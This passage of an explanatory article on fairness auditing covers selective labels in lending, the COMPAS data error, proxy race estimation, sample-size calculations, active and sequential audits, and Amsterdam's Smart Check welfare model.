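| Good borrowers with a past loan whom the new model approves | 648 of 720 (90%) | 135 of 150 (90%) | 0 points |
| Good borrowers without one whom it approves | 40 of 80 (50%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 0 points |
| **All good borrowers whom it approves** | **688 of 800 (86%)** | **210 of 300 (70%)** | **16 points** |

An auditor with repayment records sees only the first row and reports equal true-positive rates. The result is even less informative if the records cover only loans that the current model approved. Every good borrower in those records got a loan, so the true-positive rate is 100% in both groups, whatever the model does.

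Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, studied this problem using loan applications to CommBank, an Australian bank. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of all applications but received 19.7% of the loans, so the records of funded loans slightly under-represented them. The researchers then simulated funding decisions and outcomes for all applicants, and found that testing only on funded applicants gave misleading results compared with testing on everyone.

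An auditor can fill in the missing outcomes by training a separate model on past borrowers and using it to predict whether the refused applicants would have repaid. This assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same recorded facts. If a loan officer refused people because of something not recorded in the file, such as a recent job loss, the predictions will be too optimistic.

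Calder could also approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, and record whether they repay. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) proposes collecting data by this kind of exploration. It needs weaker assumptions than prediction does, but Calder would have to accept some extra defaults, and the auditor would have to wait until the loans were repaid or defaulted on. The label "would have repaid" is also slightly artificial for a refused applicant, because it describes a loan that never existed, and whether the applicant would have repaid might depend on the amount and the interest rate.

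### Mistakes in preparing the data

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that courts sometimes use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched the scores with arrest records up to the end of March 2016. The data it published became one of the most widely used datasets in research on algorithmic fairness.

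Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the people in ProPublica's dataset by the date of their COMPAS assessment and found that some should have been left out. The dataset was meant to show who reoffended within two years, but the records covered less than two years for anyone assessed after 1 April 2014. ProPublica had removed these people if they hadn't reoffended but kept them if they had. The dataset of 7,214 people therefore contained 998 reoffenders who shouldn't have been there, which raised the share who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%.

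How much this matters depends on the measure of fairness.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't reoffend but had a medium or high score, before correction | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| The same, after correction | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Had a medium or high score and reoffended, as a share of everyone with such a score, before correction | 63% | 59% |
| The same, after correction | 55% | 49% |

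The first measure, the false-positive rate, is the basis of ProPublica's best-known finding. It covers only people who didn't reoffend, and the mistake didn't affect the data on them. The false-negative rate hardly changed either, because the extra reoffenders happened to have much the same scores as the others. The company that made COMPAS had defended it with the other measure in the table, which does depend on how many people reoffend. The company used the same faulty data in its reply to ProPublica and didn't notice the error.

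To avoid this kind of mistake, a company or auditor can publish the raw records and every rule used to filter them, so that others can repeat the work. Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had done most of this. But publishing helps only if somebody checks the work, and only if the records are public or privacy law allows outsiders to see them.

Corrections also spread slowly. Peng and colleagues' 2025 paper still lists COMPAS as having 7,214 records.

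### Guessing who belongs to which group

Every group measure requires the auditor to know who is in which group, and American lenders usually can't ask. Apart from mortgages, federal law generally bars them from collecting an applicant's race, so lenders and regulators often estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, and adjusts that for where the person lives:

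chance of group B, given surname and area ∝ (share of people with that surname who are in group B) × (share of all group B members who live in that area)

The symbol ∝ means that the results for the groups still have to be scaled to add up to 1. If half of the people with an applicant's surname are in group A and half are in group B, and her area is home to 1 in every 10,000 members of group A and 3 in every 10,000 members of group B, her chance of being in group B is 75%.

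BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which isn't quite true, since relatives often live near each other. According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG misclassified 15.1% of Florida voters. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes a company's use of the method on a live system, adds that BISG's accuracy varies with age and that it sorts people into only six broad categories.

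Guessing people's group from a proxy such as their address can make a gap look larger than it is. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the lender approves them all. The poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B, and the lender refuses them all. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. But an auditor who assumes that everyone in the rich neighbourhood is in group A and everyone in the poor one is in group B measures a gap of 100 points.

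Chen and colleagues proposed using the probabilities directly instead of putting each person in one group. Each applicant in the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B. In the example this gives the correct figure, exactly 40 points, because the lender treats neighbours alike, whatever their group. If the lender treats neighbours differently by group, the weighted figure will be wrong too, as the second and third rows of this table show. The second row is another of the researchers' examples, and the third reverses it by making the lender harder on group B.

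| How the lender treats neighbours from different groups | True gap | Gap if everyone goes in the likelier group | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves group B more often, by 10 points | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Approves group B less often, by 20 points | 36 points | 48 points | 19 points |

The third row is the most worrying for an auditor. The weighted method misses nearly half of the gap because the lender discriminates between next-door neighbors.

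Guessing which group people belong to can shrink the measured gap between groups, even when the guesses are nearly always right. For example, a test set might have 9,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, with approval rates of 70% and 50%. A method that mislabels 5% of group A and 15% of group B is right about 94% of people. Because group A is much larger, more than a third of the people labeled as group B are actually in group A. If the mistakes are unrelated to approval, the measured gap is about 13 points instead of 20.

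Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, proved a general version of this for the regression models that regulators often use. They also compared guessed race with self-reported race, using North Carolina voter records and car insurance prices by postcode area. Using guessed race made some differences between groups look too small and others too large, because the errors in the guesses varied with the area's racial make-up and wealth. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending in which errors in guessed race changed the measured approval gap by up to 43%.

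Better guessing can't fully solve this. Kallus and colleagues showed in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) that the true gap generally can't be determined from such estimates alone. An auditor can still calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data, and if the whole range is above 10 points, Calder fails. Often, though, the range will include the limit, leaving the result unclear. A newer method, BIRDiE, gives a single corrected figure, but Xin and colleagues explain that it assumes a surname has no connection with the decision once race, location and the other recorded facts are known. That assumption fails if a model or loan officer reacts to names.

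The simplest remedy for missing demographic data is to ask people for it. US rules let lenders invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, but only for checking compliance. A test set built from the answers is representative only if the people who answer resemble those who don't, and someone who expects discrimination may prefer to leave the question blank.

### Benchmarks from another time

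Much of the evidence about fairness methods comes from a few old public datasets. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset the field's de facto benchmark. Adult comes from a 1994 American survey, and more than 300 fairness papers had used it by 2021, when Ding and colleagues traced its origins.

"Retiring Adult" found that the age of the UCI Adult dataset was only part of the problem. The dataset's $50,000 income cut-off was high for 1994, when about 76% of people earned less, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A model can therefore be right about most Black people and women by predicting that none of them earns that much. A standard model was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women, whereas researchers usually find lower accuracy for these groups.

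To see how much the cut-off mattered, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey with exact incomes and tried cut-offs from $6,000 to about $70,000. Making the approval rates equal reduced accuracy far more near $25,000, which is close to the median, than at $50,000. The small loss of accuracy in the older papers is mainly specific to the $50,000 cut-off, so a company that read them might underestimate how much accuracy it would lose by making its own model fair.

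"Retiring Adult" replaces the Adult dataset with newer tasks about income, employment, health insurance, housing and commuting. The data cover every state from 2014 to 2018. One method for reducing the gap between groups cut it by 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Another method lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others. The gaps barely changed over those five years, so where a dataset comes from may matter more than its exact year.

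Newer data didn't make the models fairer. With the 1994 survey, a standard model's true-positive rate was 11.5 percentage points lower for Black people than for White people. With more than thirty times as many records from 2018, the gap was 14.8 points.

The new datasets are good for comparing methods, because working in all fifty states is a harder test than working on Adult. But an auditor who uses them to audit a particular company must also assume that its applicants resemble the people who answer the census, and the data covers only the United States. The datasets also record income but not loan repayment, so Calder's auditor would need another source for repayment data.

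### Hiring prompts that are too simple

Some employers now use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to screen job applications. The model receives the applicant's résumé and a prompt, the employer's written instructions, so a test set has to represent the prompts as well as the people. Researchers usually take a résumé, change only the name or another sign of race or sex, and check whether the model's answer changes.

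Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first tested models with short prompts like those in earlier studies. These prompts included an instruction not to discriminate, and the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The same models' interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%.

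In every case with a significant difference, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that diversity statements on the careers pages might be the cause, but the bias remained after those statements were removed. Small changes in the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking three leading models to reason before answering removed the bias, but adding the instruction about the top 10% brought it back.

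Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal their bias. Researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned either. Removing names wasn't enough to prevent bias, because the models also responded to the mention of a historically Black college.

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias, usually to below 1%, by editing the models' internal activity. An auditor would still need realistic prompts to check whether this repair had worked. The study's own prompts weren't fully realistic, because most lacked a detailed job description. The study also compared only Black with White candidates and men with women.

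Other researchers have made different parts of the test more realistic. *HALF* (2025) uses real job advertisements and résumés from a technology recruitment site, but signals each candidate's background with an opening phrase such as "Arab female software engineer", which few applicants would write. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests 18 models using subtler signs in anonymous résumés, such as listing Tamil as a language. In one of its tests, the model chooses between a résumé with such a sign and an equivalent one without it. A fair model should pick each résumé half the time. The researchers acknowledge that employers may instead have candidates assessed one at a time.

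Results for one model may not apply to its successors. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications each. The only model from 2023 favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points, similar to the bias that field experiments have found in human recruiters. Later generations showed the opposite bias. The researchers used one standard prompt with a yes-or-no answer, so their results are useful for comparing models but can't show how any of them would behave with a particular employer's instructions. A review in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the wording of the job description may affect which sex a model favours.

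An auditor of a hiring system should test it with the employer's actual prompt, job descriptions and selection rate, using résumés from real applicants. This works only if the employer hands over the prompt it uses and doesn't change it afterwards. Adding a single sentence to the prompt can bring the bias back, so a commitment that seals the model should also seal the prompt.

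## How many cases an audit needs

An auditor can draw a test set from exactly the right people and still get the wrong answer by chance. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 of Calder's applicants at random, and 900 turn out to belong to group A and 100 to group B. The model approves about half of each group. Over many such samples, the typical chance error in the measured gap, called the standard error, would be

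√(0.5 × 0.5 / 900 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.053

or 5.3 points. About 95% of samples give a gap within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way.

With a pass mark of 5 points, this audit would be close to useless. It would fail a model with no gap about a third of the time, and pass a model with a true gap of 10 points about one time in six.

Nearly all of the margin of error comes from group B. Testing a million people from group A instead of 900 would only cut the margin from 10.3 points to 9.8. Keeping the total at 1,000 but testing 500 people from each group would cut it to 6.2. Halving that margin would take four times as many people.

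### A pass mark that allows for chance

In commit-sample-prove, the auditor sets the pass mark a little above the fairness limit, t. A model passes if its measured gap is at most t + 2δ, where δ is the error the auditor will accept in each group's approval rate. Luck and colleagues worked out how often this rule passes an unfair model with a true gap above t + 4δ.

1. To pass, such a model needs a measured gap more than 2δ below its true gap.
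2. The gap is the difference between two approval rates, so at least one of the measured rates must be wrong by at least δ.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that in a group of n people is at most 2·exp(−2nδ²).
4. Adding the chances for the two groups, and using the smaller group's n for both, gives

chance of passing the model ≤ 4·exp(−2nδ²)

The same steps give the same limit on the chance of failing a model whose true gap is t or less.

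For a 5% chance, n has to be ln 80 / (2δ²). With δ at 2 points, that is about 5,500 people from the smaller group. If that group is a tenth of the population, a simple random sample needs about 55,000 people to include enough of them. An auditor who can sample each group separately needs only about 11,000, or 5,500 from each.

This is how the numbers change with δ if the limit is 5 points:

| δ | Pass mark | True gap above which a pass has at most a 5% chance | People needed from the smaller group | Simple random sample, if that group is a tenth |
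|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 points | 9 points | 21,900 | 219,000 |
| 2 points | 9 points | 13 points | 5,500 | 55,000 |
| 5 points | 15 points | 25 points | 880 | 8,800 |

The arrangement favours the company. In the middle row, a model with a true gap of 8 points will probably pass, even though it breaks the 5-point limit. An auditor who wants 10 points to be a firm ceiling has to set the pass mark lower to allow for error. With δ at 2 points, the pass mark becomes 6, and Calder can count on passing only if its true gap is 2 points or less. Deciding who bears the uncertainty between 2 and 10 points is the burden-of-proof choice that Cen and Alur describe.

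### Why fewer people may be enough

The bound is very conservative. With 5,500 people from group B, 49,500 from group A, and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the measured gap is about 0.7 points. A model with a true gap of 13 points would pass only if chance error lowered the measured gap by at least 4 points. The probability of that is roughly one in 100 million, while the bound guarantees only that it is below one in 20.

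Some of the slack comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every possible approval rate. More comes from treating group A as if it were as small as group B, and from counting errors that would help the auditor by making the gap look bigger. With a normal (bell-curve) approximation instead, about 470 people from group B and 4,200 from group A would keep the chance of each kind of mistake to 5%.

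The bell curve is an approximation, though, and it gets less accurate with small groups and with approval rates near 0% or 100%. Luck and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for any model, which requires a larger sample. The choice of formula doesn't always change the verdict. For the 14-point gap that the auditor measured on 1,500 applications, the bell curve narrows the range from 2.7–25.3 points to about 9–19, which still includes the 10-point limit.

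Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, start from the size of gap the auditor wants to catch. They calculate how many cases give the audit enough power, meaning a high enough chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists:

total cases = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance A / share A + variance B / share B) / (true gap − tolerated gap)²

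The 1.96 keeps the chance of failing a compliant model to at most 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. Each group's share is its fraction of the test set. For approval rates, a group's variance is its rate times one minus its rate, which is 0.25 when the rate is 50%.

If the tolerated gap is 5 points, the true gap is 13 and group B makes up a tenth of the test set, the auditor needs about 3,400 people for 80% power and 5,600 for 95%. Even the larger number is about a tenth of what the cautious bound requires. But if the true gap is only 7 points, 80% power takes about 55,000 people, and the auditor would need a large sample whichever formula they used.

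Singh and colleagues show that, to make the best use of a budget, the auditor should sample each group in proportion to the standard deviation of the measure in that group, which may mean groups of unequal size. If Calder approves 50% of group A and 10% of group B, five-eighths of the test set should come from group A, because the same number of cases gives a less precise estimate of its approval rate. The auditor has to guess these rates in advance from training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study.

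The number of cases needed also depends on which measure the auditor compares. For an income-prediction model trained on American survey data, Singh and colleagues found that comparing true-positive rates took about 1.6 times as many cases as comparing approval rates. That ratio depends on the model. True-positive rates use only the people who would repay, which raises the number needed, but a rate near 90% varies less than one near 50%, which lowers it. By the same formulas, an audit of Calder's Model 1 with equal groups would need over a third fewer people for true-positive rates than for approval rates, but almost three times as many for false-positive rates, because so few applicants default. An auditor checking equalized odds needs both rates, so the test set must include enough defaulters to compare false-positive rates.

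This test presumes that the model complies, so a small audit that finds no violation may have had too few cases to detect one. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing itself might prefer to presume unfairness and try to disprove it.

### Small groups, and many of them

So far we have considered only two groups. A regulator may also care about young women in group B, or older men in group A, and each combination is smaller than the groups it comes from. Testing many combinations also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests 50 groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly fair model will produce 2.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%.

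A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of groups, so each test gets 0.1%. This works, but it requires more data than necessary when groups overlap. Young women count among both the women and the young people, so errors in those three groups tend to occur together.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) accounts for the overlap with a method called the bootstrap. The auditor draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and sees how far each group's figure moves. After hundreds of repeats, the auditor knows how large the worst error across all the groups tends to be, and can set margins that cover every group at once. These margins depend on group size, because a single margin wide enough for the smallest group would be too wide to be useful for the others. The tradeoff is slightly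 wider margins for the largest groups.

They also separate certifying a group from flagging it. Certifying a group means declaring that the model treats it acceptably. A wrong certificate could leave people unprotected, so the auditor limits the chance of issuing even one. Flagging a group means marking it for investigation because the model may be treating it badly. For flags, the auditor limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. This looser standard finds more problems.

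Cherian and Candès applied the second standard to COMPAS, with records of 6,781 defendants and every combination of race, sex and age group. They looked for groups whose false-positive rate was at least 5 points above average, and kept the false discovery rate to 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, it traced the problem mainly to the younger ones. A comparison of Black and White defendants alone would have missed the part that age plays. (False-positive rates are also the figures that the mistake in ProPublica's data left unchanged.)

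Certification needs a lot of data. In one simulation, 100 cases were enough to certify only about 15% of the groups that met the standard, while 1,600 were enough to certify 71%.

Some groups are too small for any test to show that a model is unfair to them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how small. If a model refuses half of the population, a group of 10 people needs at least 9 refusals before the difference is statistically significant. If the model refuses 90% of the population, as an employer's screening tool might, the group needs at least 35 people, and in a group of that size the model must have refused all 35. A model that ignored group membership would refuse 35 people in a row about 2.5% of the time, and with 34 people the chance is higher than the test allows. Unfairness to a small group is therefore harder to show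 when the decision is more selective.

The test uses the bell curve if there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group, and a Bayesian method otherwise. The Bayesian method starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally plausible, uses the observed counts to update how plausible each one is, and then simulates thousands of gaps that could have produced the data. The auditor reports a violation if the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero.

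The researchers compared the adaptive test with a fixed 10-point threshold, using models trained on 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half of the splits, so the verdict depended on who was in the test set. The adaptive test gave the same verdict every time. For a large group in Adult, the fixed threshold missed a gap of less than 10 points that was far too consistent to be chance.

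Ferrara and colleagues test whether the gap is exactly zero, so with enough data almost every model would fail. With 20,000 people in each group and approval near 50%, a gap of 1 point would count as a violation. A regulator that tolerates 10 points should instead test whether the gap is above 10. In small groups, the test is more likely to miss a real gap, and with only 10 people an auditor would find "no significant violation" for almost any model. The test also handles one group at a time, so an auditor who runs it on 50 groups still needs to correct for the number of tests.

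### Stopping early

An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance has to plan for enough cases to judge a borderline model, even if the model turns out to be plainly unfair. A sequential audit checks the evidence after each case and stops when it is strong enough. The auditor can't recalculate an ordinary 95% margin each time, because a fair model will eventually fall outside it if the auditor checks enough times.

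*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio instead. After each case, the auditor finds the pair of approval rates more than 5 points apart that best fits the data, and the best-fitting pair that is 5 points or less apart. The model fails if the first pair fits about 16 times better than the second, and passes if the second fits about 5 times better than the first. The researchers tested this on neural networks that predict income, comparing men and women, with a 4,000-case limit and 20 runs for each model. Each row of the table covers two models.

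| Data and measure | True gap | Average cases used | Runs that reached no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, approval rates | 17 points | 191 to 215 | None |
| California census survey, approval rates | About 9 points | 2,349 to 2,412 | 25% to 30% |
| Adult, true-positive rates | About 8 points | 2,492 to 2,751 | 70% to 80% |
| California census survey, true-positive rates | 1 to 2 points | 1,257 to 2,711 | 0% to 30% |

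So the audit saves a great many cases when a violation is flagrant and a modest number when the verdict is close. The only wrong verdicts were in the last row, where the audit failed one compliant model in 2 of its 20 runs. An audit with a fixed sample did much better on Adult's true-positive rates, getting every verdict right, but its sample was the entire pool of 3,362 cases, which the researchers had also used to define the right verdicts.

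Pitsiorlas and colleagues also gave the auditor the networks' raw scores. For approval rates in California, this cut the average number of cases needed from about 2,400 to 700. But the test then compares the groups' average scores instead of the decisions, which is the same weakness FairZK has. For true-positive rates, raw scores didn't consistently help and left more of the California audits undecided. The stopping thresholds are rules of thumb borrowed from a simpler test, so the researchers don't claim exact error rates for them.

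### Choosing the questions

Active auditing needs fewer cases because the auditor chooses which ones to test. Suppose the auditor knows that Calder's model approves everyone above some income, but not what that income is. The auditor asks about an applicant earning £50,000, then one earning £25,000 or £75,000 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the remaining range. If incomes run up to £100,000, ten questions are enough to place the cut-off within £100. An auditor who also knows how incomes are distributed in each group can then calculate the gap without testing anyone else.

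*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how many queries an auditor needs when they know what family of models the company uses, and know the population well enough to calculate any candidate model's gap. Random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Yan and Zhang found another method for models that add up weighted facts and approve people above a cut-off, when the facts follow a bell curve in each group. It needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of facts, and greater precision requires very few extra queries. They also proved that no method can do much better than whichever of these two needs fewer queries, so with enough facts the auditor may as well sample at random.

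For other kinds of model, they described the best possible method that makes no random choices, and proved that even estimating how many queries it needs would take an impractical amount of computing. They also offered a randomized version that is faster but needs somewhat more queries.

Yan and Zhang also wanted audit results that would remain valid if the company later replaced its model with another that gave the same answers to the audit's questions. This guarantee can require far more queries. In one of their examples, a handful of random queries is enough to estimate the gap, but the guarantee requires asking about roughly half of all possible applicants. A commitment protects against replacement with fewer queries, because it lets the auditor detect the change directly.

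In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the auditor sends applicants in pairs, one from each group. The company reports only the difference between the two decisions, which is +1 if the model approves only the person from group A, −1 if it approves only the person from group B, and 0 if it treats them alike. If 100 random pairs produce 30 replies of +1 and 16 of −1, the estimated gap is 14 percentage points. The auditor can't tell from a 0 whether the model approved both people or refused both, which makes the model harder to copy. The auditor can also use the replies to find where the gap is largest, for example among applicants with low incomes.

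Ajarra and Basu's algorithm, ALeBi, queries the model only about pairs whose answer can't be worked out from earlier replies. Like Yan and Zhang, they assume a known family of models and a pool of applicants' details, and the auditor must also decide in advance how to pair people. The number of queries depends on how many pairs could each be the only one that distinguishes one candidate model from another, a quantity they call the inter-group star number. At worst, halving the permitted error roughly doubles the queries, whereas random sampling would need four times as many. A second version tolerates some false replies from the company, as long as each reply is more likely to be true than false.

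These methods reduce the number of queries, which helps when each one requires a slow zero-knowledge proof, but they don't greatly reduce the amount of data needed about people. To calculate the gap between groups from what is known about the model, the auditor still needs a large, representative set of applicants' details, including their groups. Knowing the model's family is also a strong assumption for an outsider. Assuming only a broad family helps little, because one as flexible as XGBoost's leaves a great many candidate models to rule out.

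### Do training certificates avoid the problem?

A certificate about a fixed set of training files has no sampling error. If Calder proves that its tree has a gap of 4 points on 30,000 files, that figure needs no margin of error for those files.

As soon as Calder claims that the tree will treat future applicants the same way, the files become a sample, and a worse one than an auditor's fresh test set of the same size, because the algorithm may have fitted the tree to their quirks. To allow for this in the earlier bound, the calculation has to cover every model the algorithm could have chosen. With N possible models, the number of people needed from the smaller group rises from ln 80 / 2δ² to

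n = ln(80N) / 2δ²

A tree with seven questions, each chosen from 1,000 possibilities, can take 10²¹ forms. With δ at 2 points, allowing for all of them raises n from 5,500 to about 66,000. This estimate is also cautious, and more refined methods need fewer cases, but n does rise. Holding files back for a final test, as Seldonian algorithms do, removes the factor N and restores the ordinary margin of error.

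A company may have far more files than an auditor can collect, so its margin of error could be smaller than the auditor's, provided the files come from the right population. OATH avoids sampling error by counting everyone who applied. But if a 14-point gap among 1,500 applicants is used to forecast the next month's gap, it has the same margin of error as any other sample of that size, about 5 points either way.

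## Whether fairness achieved in training lasts in use

Even that 5-point margin assumes that next month's applicants come from the same population as this month's and that Calder handles their applications in the same way. Advocates of certifying during training have to assume more. They start from a learning algorithm that limits unfairness, and conclude that the trained model is fair and that people will get fair decisions from it. Fairness can be lost in four places along the way:

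1. between the training files and new cases from the same population
2. between one population and another
3. between the model's score and the final decision
4. between the model the company certified and the model it uses

### From training files to decisions

A model can do far worse on new cases than on the audit data, even if the population stays the same. Luck and colleagues certified a model as over 99% accurate on an audit dataset, but it was less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same population.

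If the population changes, more files from the old population won't help. Take the Calder model that approves 60% of everyone except rural members of group B, of whom it approves 30%. Suppose a tenth of the group B training files are rural, and Calder constrains the training to remove the resulting 3-point gap in approval rates. The new model approves 63% of group B in cities and 33% in rural areas, which closes the gap on the training files. But if half of the group B applicants who use the app are rural, the model approves 48% of group B, and the gap is 12 points, compared with 15 for the old model.

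A company can also create a gap without retraining the model. Suppose Calder's cut-off is 0.5, and 60% of each group scores above it. Calder then raises the cut-off to 0.7 to reduce its losses. If 40% of group A and 20% of group B score above that, the gap goes from zero to 20 percentage points.

The staff who use a system also affect whether its fairness lasts. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, uses TalentClue, a commercial search platform, to find candidates for employers. An analyst at the agency turns a vacancy into filters and keywords, TalentClue returns matching profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022 for the audit firm Eticas.

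Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the men's rate, just below the usual 0.8 benchmark. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit from either year would have been a poor guide to the other. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An auditor who tested only how TalentClue treated the candidates in the data would have missed the absence of older candidates.

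Galdón-Clavell couldn't separate the platform's effect from the analysts'. The agency kept no record of the keywords, the profiles that TalentClue left out or the analysts' reasons for choosing people, and TalentClue's ranking method is secret. Small differences also multiply across stages. If women pass each of four stages at 94% of the men's rate, every stage meets the 0.8 benchmark, but women get through all four at 78% of the men's rate.

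A commitment can close the last gap, between the certified model and the one in use, but only if it covers the cut-off as well as the model. Whenever the company retrains the model, it has to make a new commitment and get the new model certified.

### Who vouches for the training data

A training certificate does not show that the company's training data resembles real applicants. Calder could train only on customers from its wealthiest branches and still produce a valid proof that it followed the training rules.

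An auditor needs to know whether the records are genuine and representative. Digital signatures from the records' sources could help show that they are genuine. If a credit bureau signed each repayment record, Calder could prove that every training file had a valid signature without revealing the files. Calder might still leave out some genuine records, so the bureau would also need to sign a count of the records it had supplied, perhaps broken down by group.

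*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) develops ways for a company to prove a statistic about its training data, such as the share of records that describe women, without revealing the records.

In the method that takes the least computation, the auditor infers the share of women in the training data from the model itself, so the company has to hand over its model but not its data. The auditor trains 1,000 small models on datasets with known shares of women, then trains a classifier to recognize the share from a model's weights. The researchers set the test to accept no more than about 5% of models that didn't meet the requirement. On census data, it then recognized every model trained entirely on men or entirely on women. But when the requirement was roughly half women, it accepted only 13% of the models that met it.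 The method therefore works worst for the requirement of roughly half, which a regulator is much more likely to set than all or none.

The researchers' other method is exact. The company splits each number in its data into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two independent servers. To split the number 7, for example, it could send 62 to one server and 45 to the other. These add up to 107, and the last two digits give 7. Neither server can learn anything from its own share, but each can add up the shares it holds, and combining the two totals gives the true total. The servers count the records this way and then train the model on the same shares, so the company can't pass the check with one dataset and train on another.

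Counting takes very little work. Training a small neural network took 18 to 35 minutes, but the servers had to exchange 229 to 1,438 GB of data. The auditor also has to trust the two servers not to pool their shares. Duddu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the less demanding test and letting any company that fails it ask for the exact one.

They call a suitable mix of people in the training data a prerequisite for fairness, which is a little too strong. A model trained on an unbalanced dataset can still treat two groups equally, and balancing the data doesn't guarantee a fair model. Attesting to a group's share of the data also covers only what the auditor asked about. Calder's files could contain the right proportion of group B but hardly anyone from the countryside, or they could contain the right people but have unreliable labels.

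### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam ran into several of these problems with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 that was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved an investigation. Investigators could ask for applicants' bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

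Amsterdam gave the code and several versions of its welfare fraud model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw, a Dutch newspaper. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for the city to run on the real data, and the city sent back totals. This arrangement, described in Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, requires some trust in the city. The detailed results are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

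Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It didn't use sex, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model that lets people see which facts led to a score.

Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations of people whom somebody had already found suspicious, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Staff had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

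This is how the original model treated people with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and better by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure was also more practical, because the city could calculate it by investigating only the people the model flagged, while the third measure requires knowing who else didn't need investigating.

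Before using the model on anyone, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do, and found the opposite bias.

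### Reweighting the files

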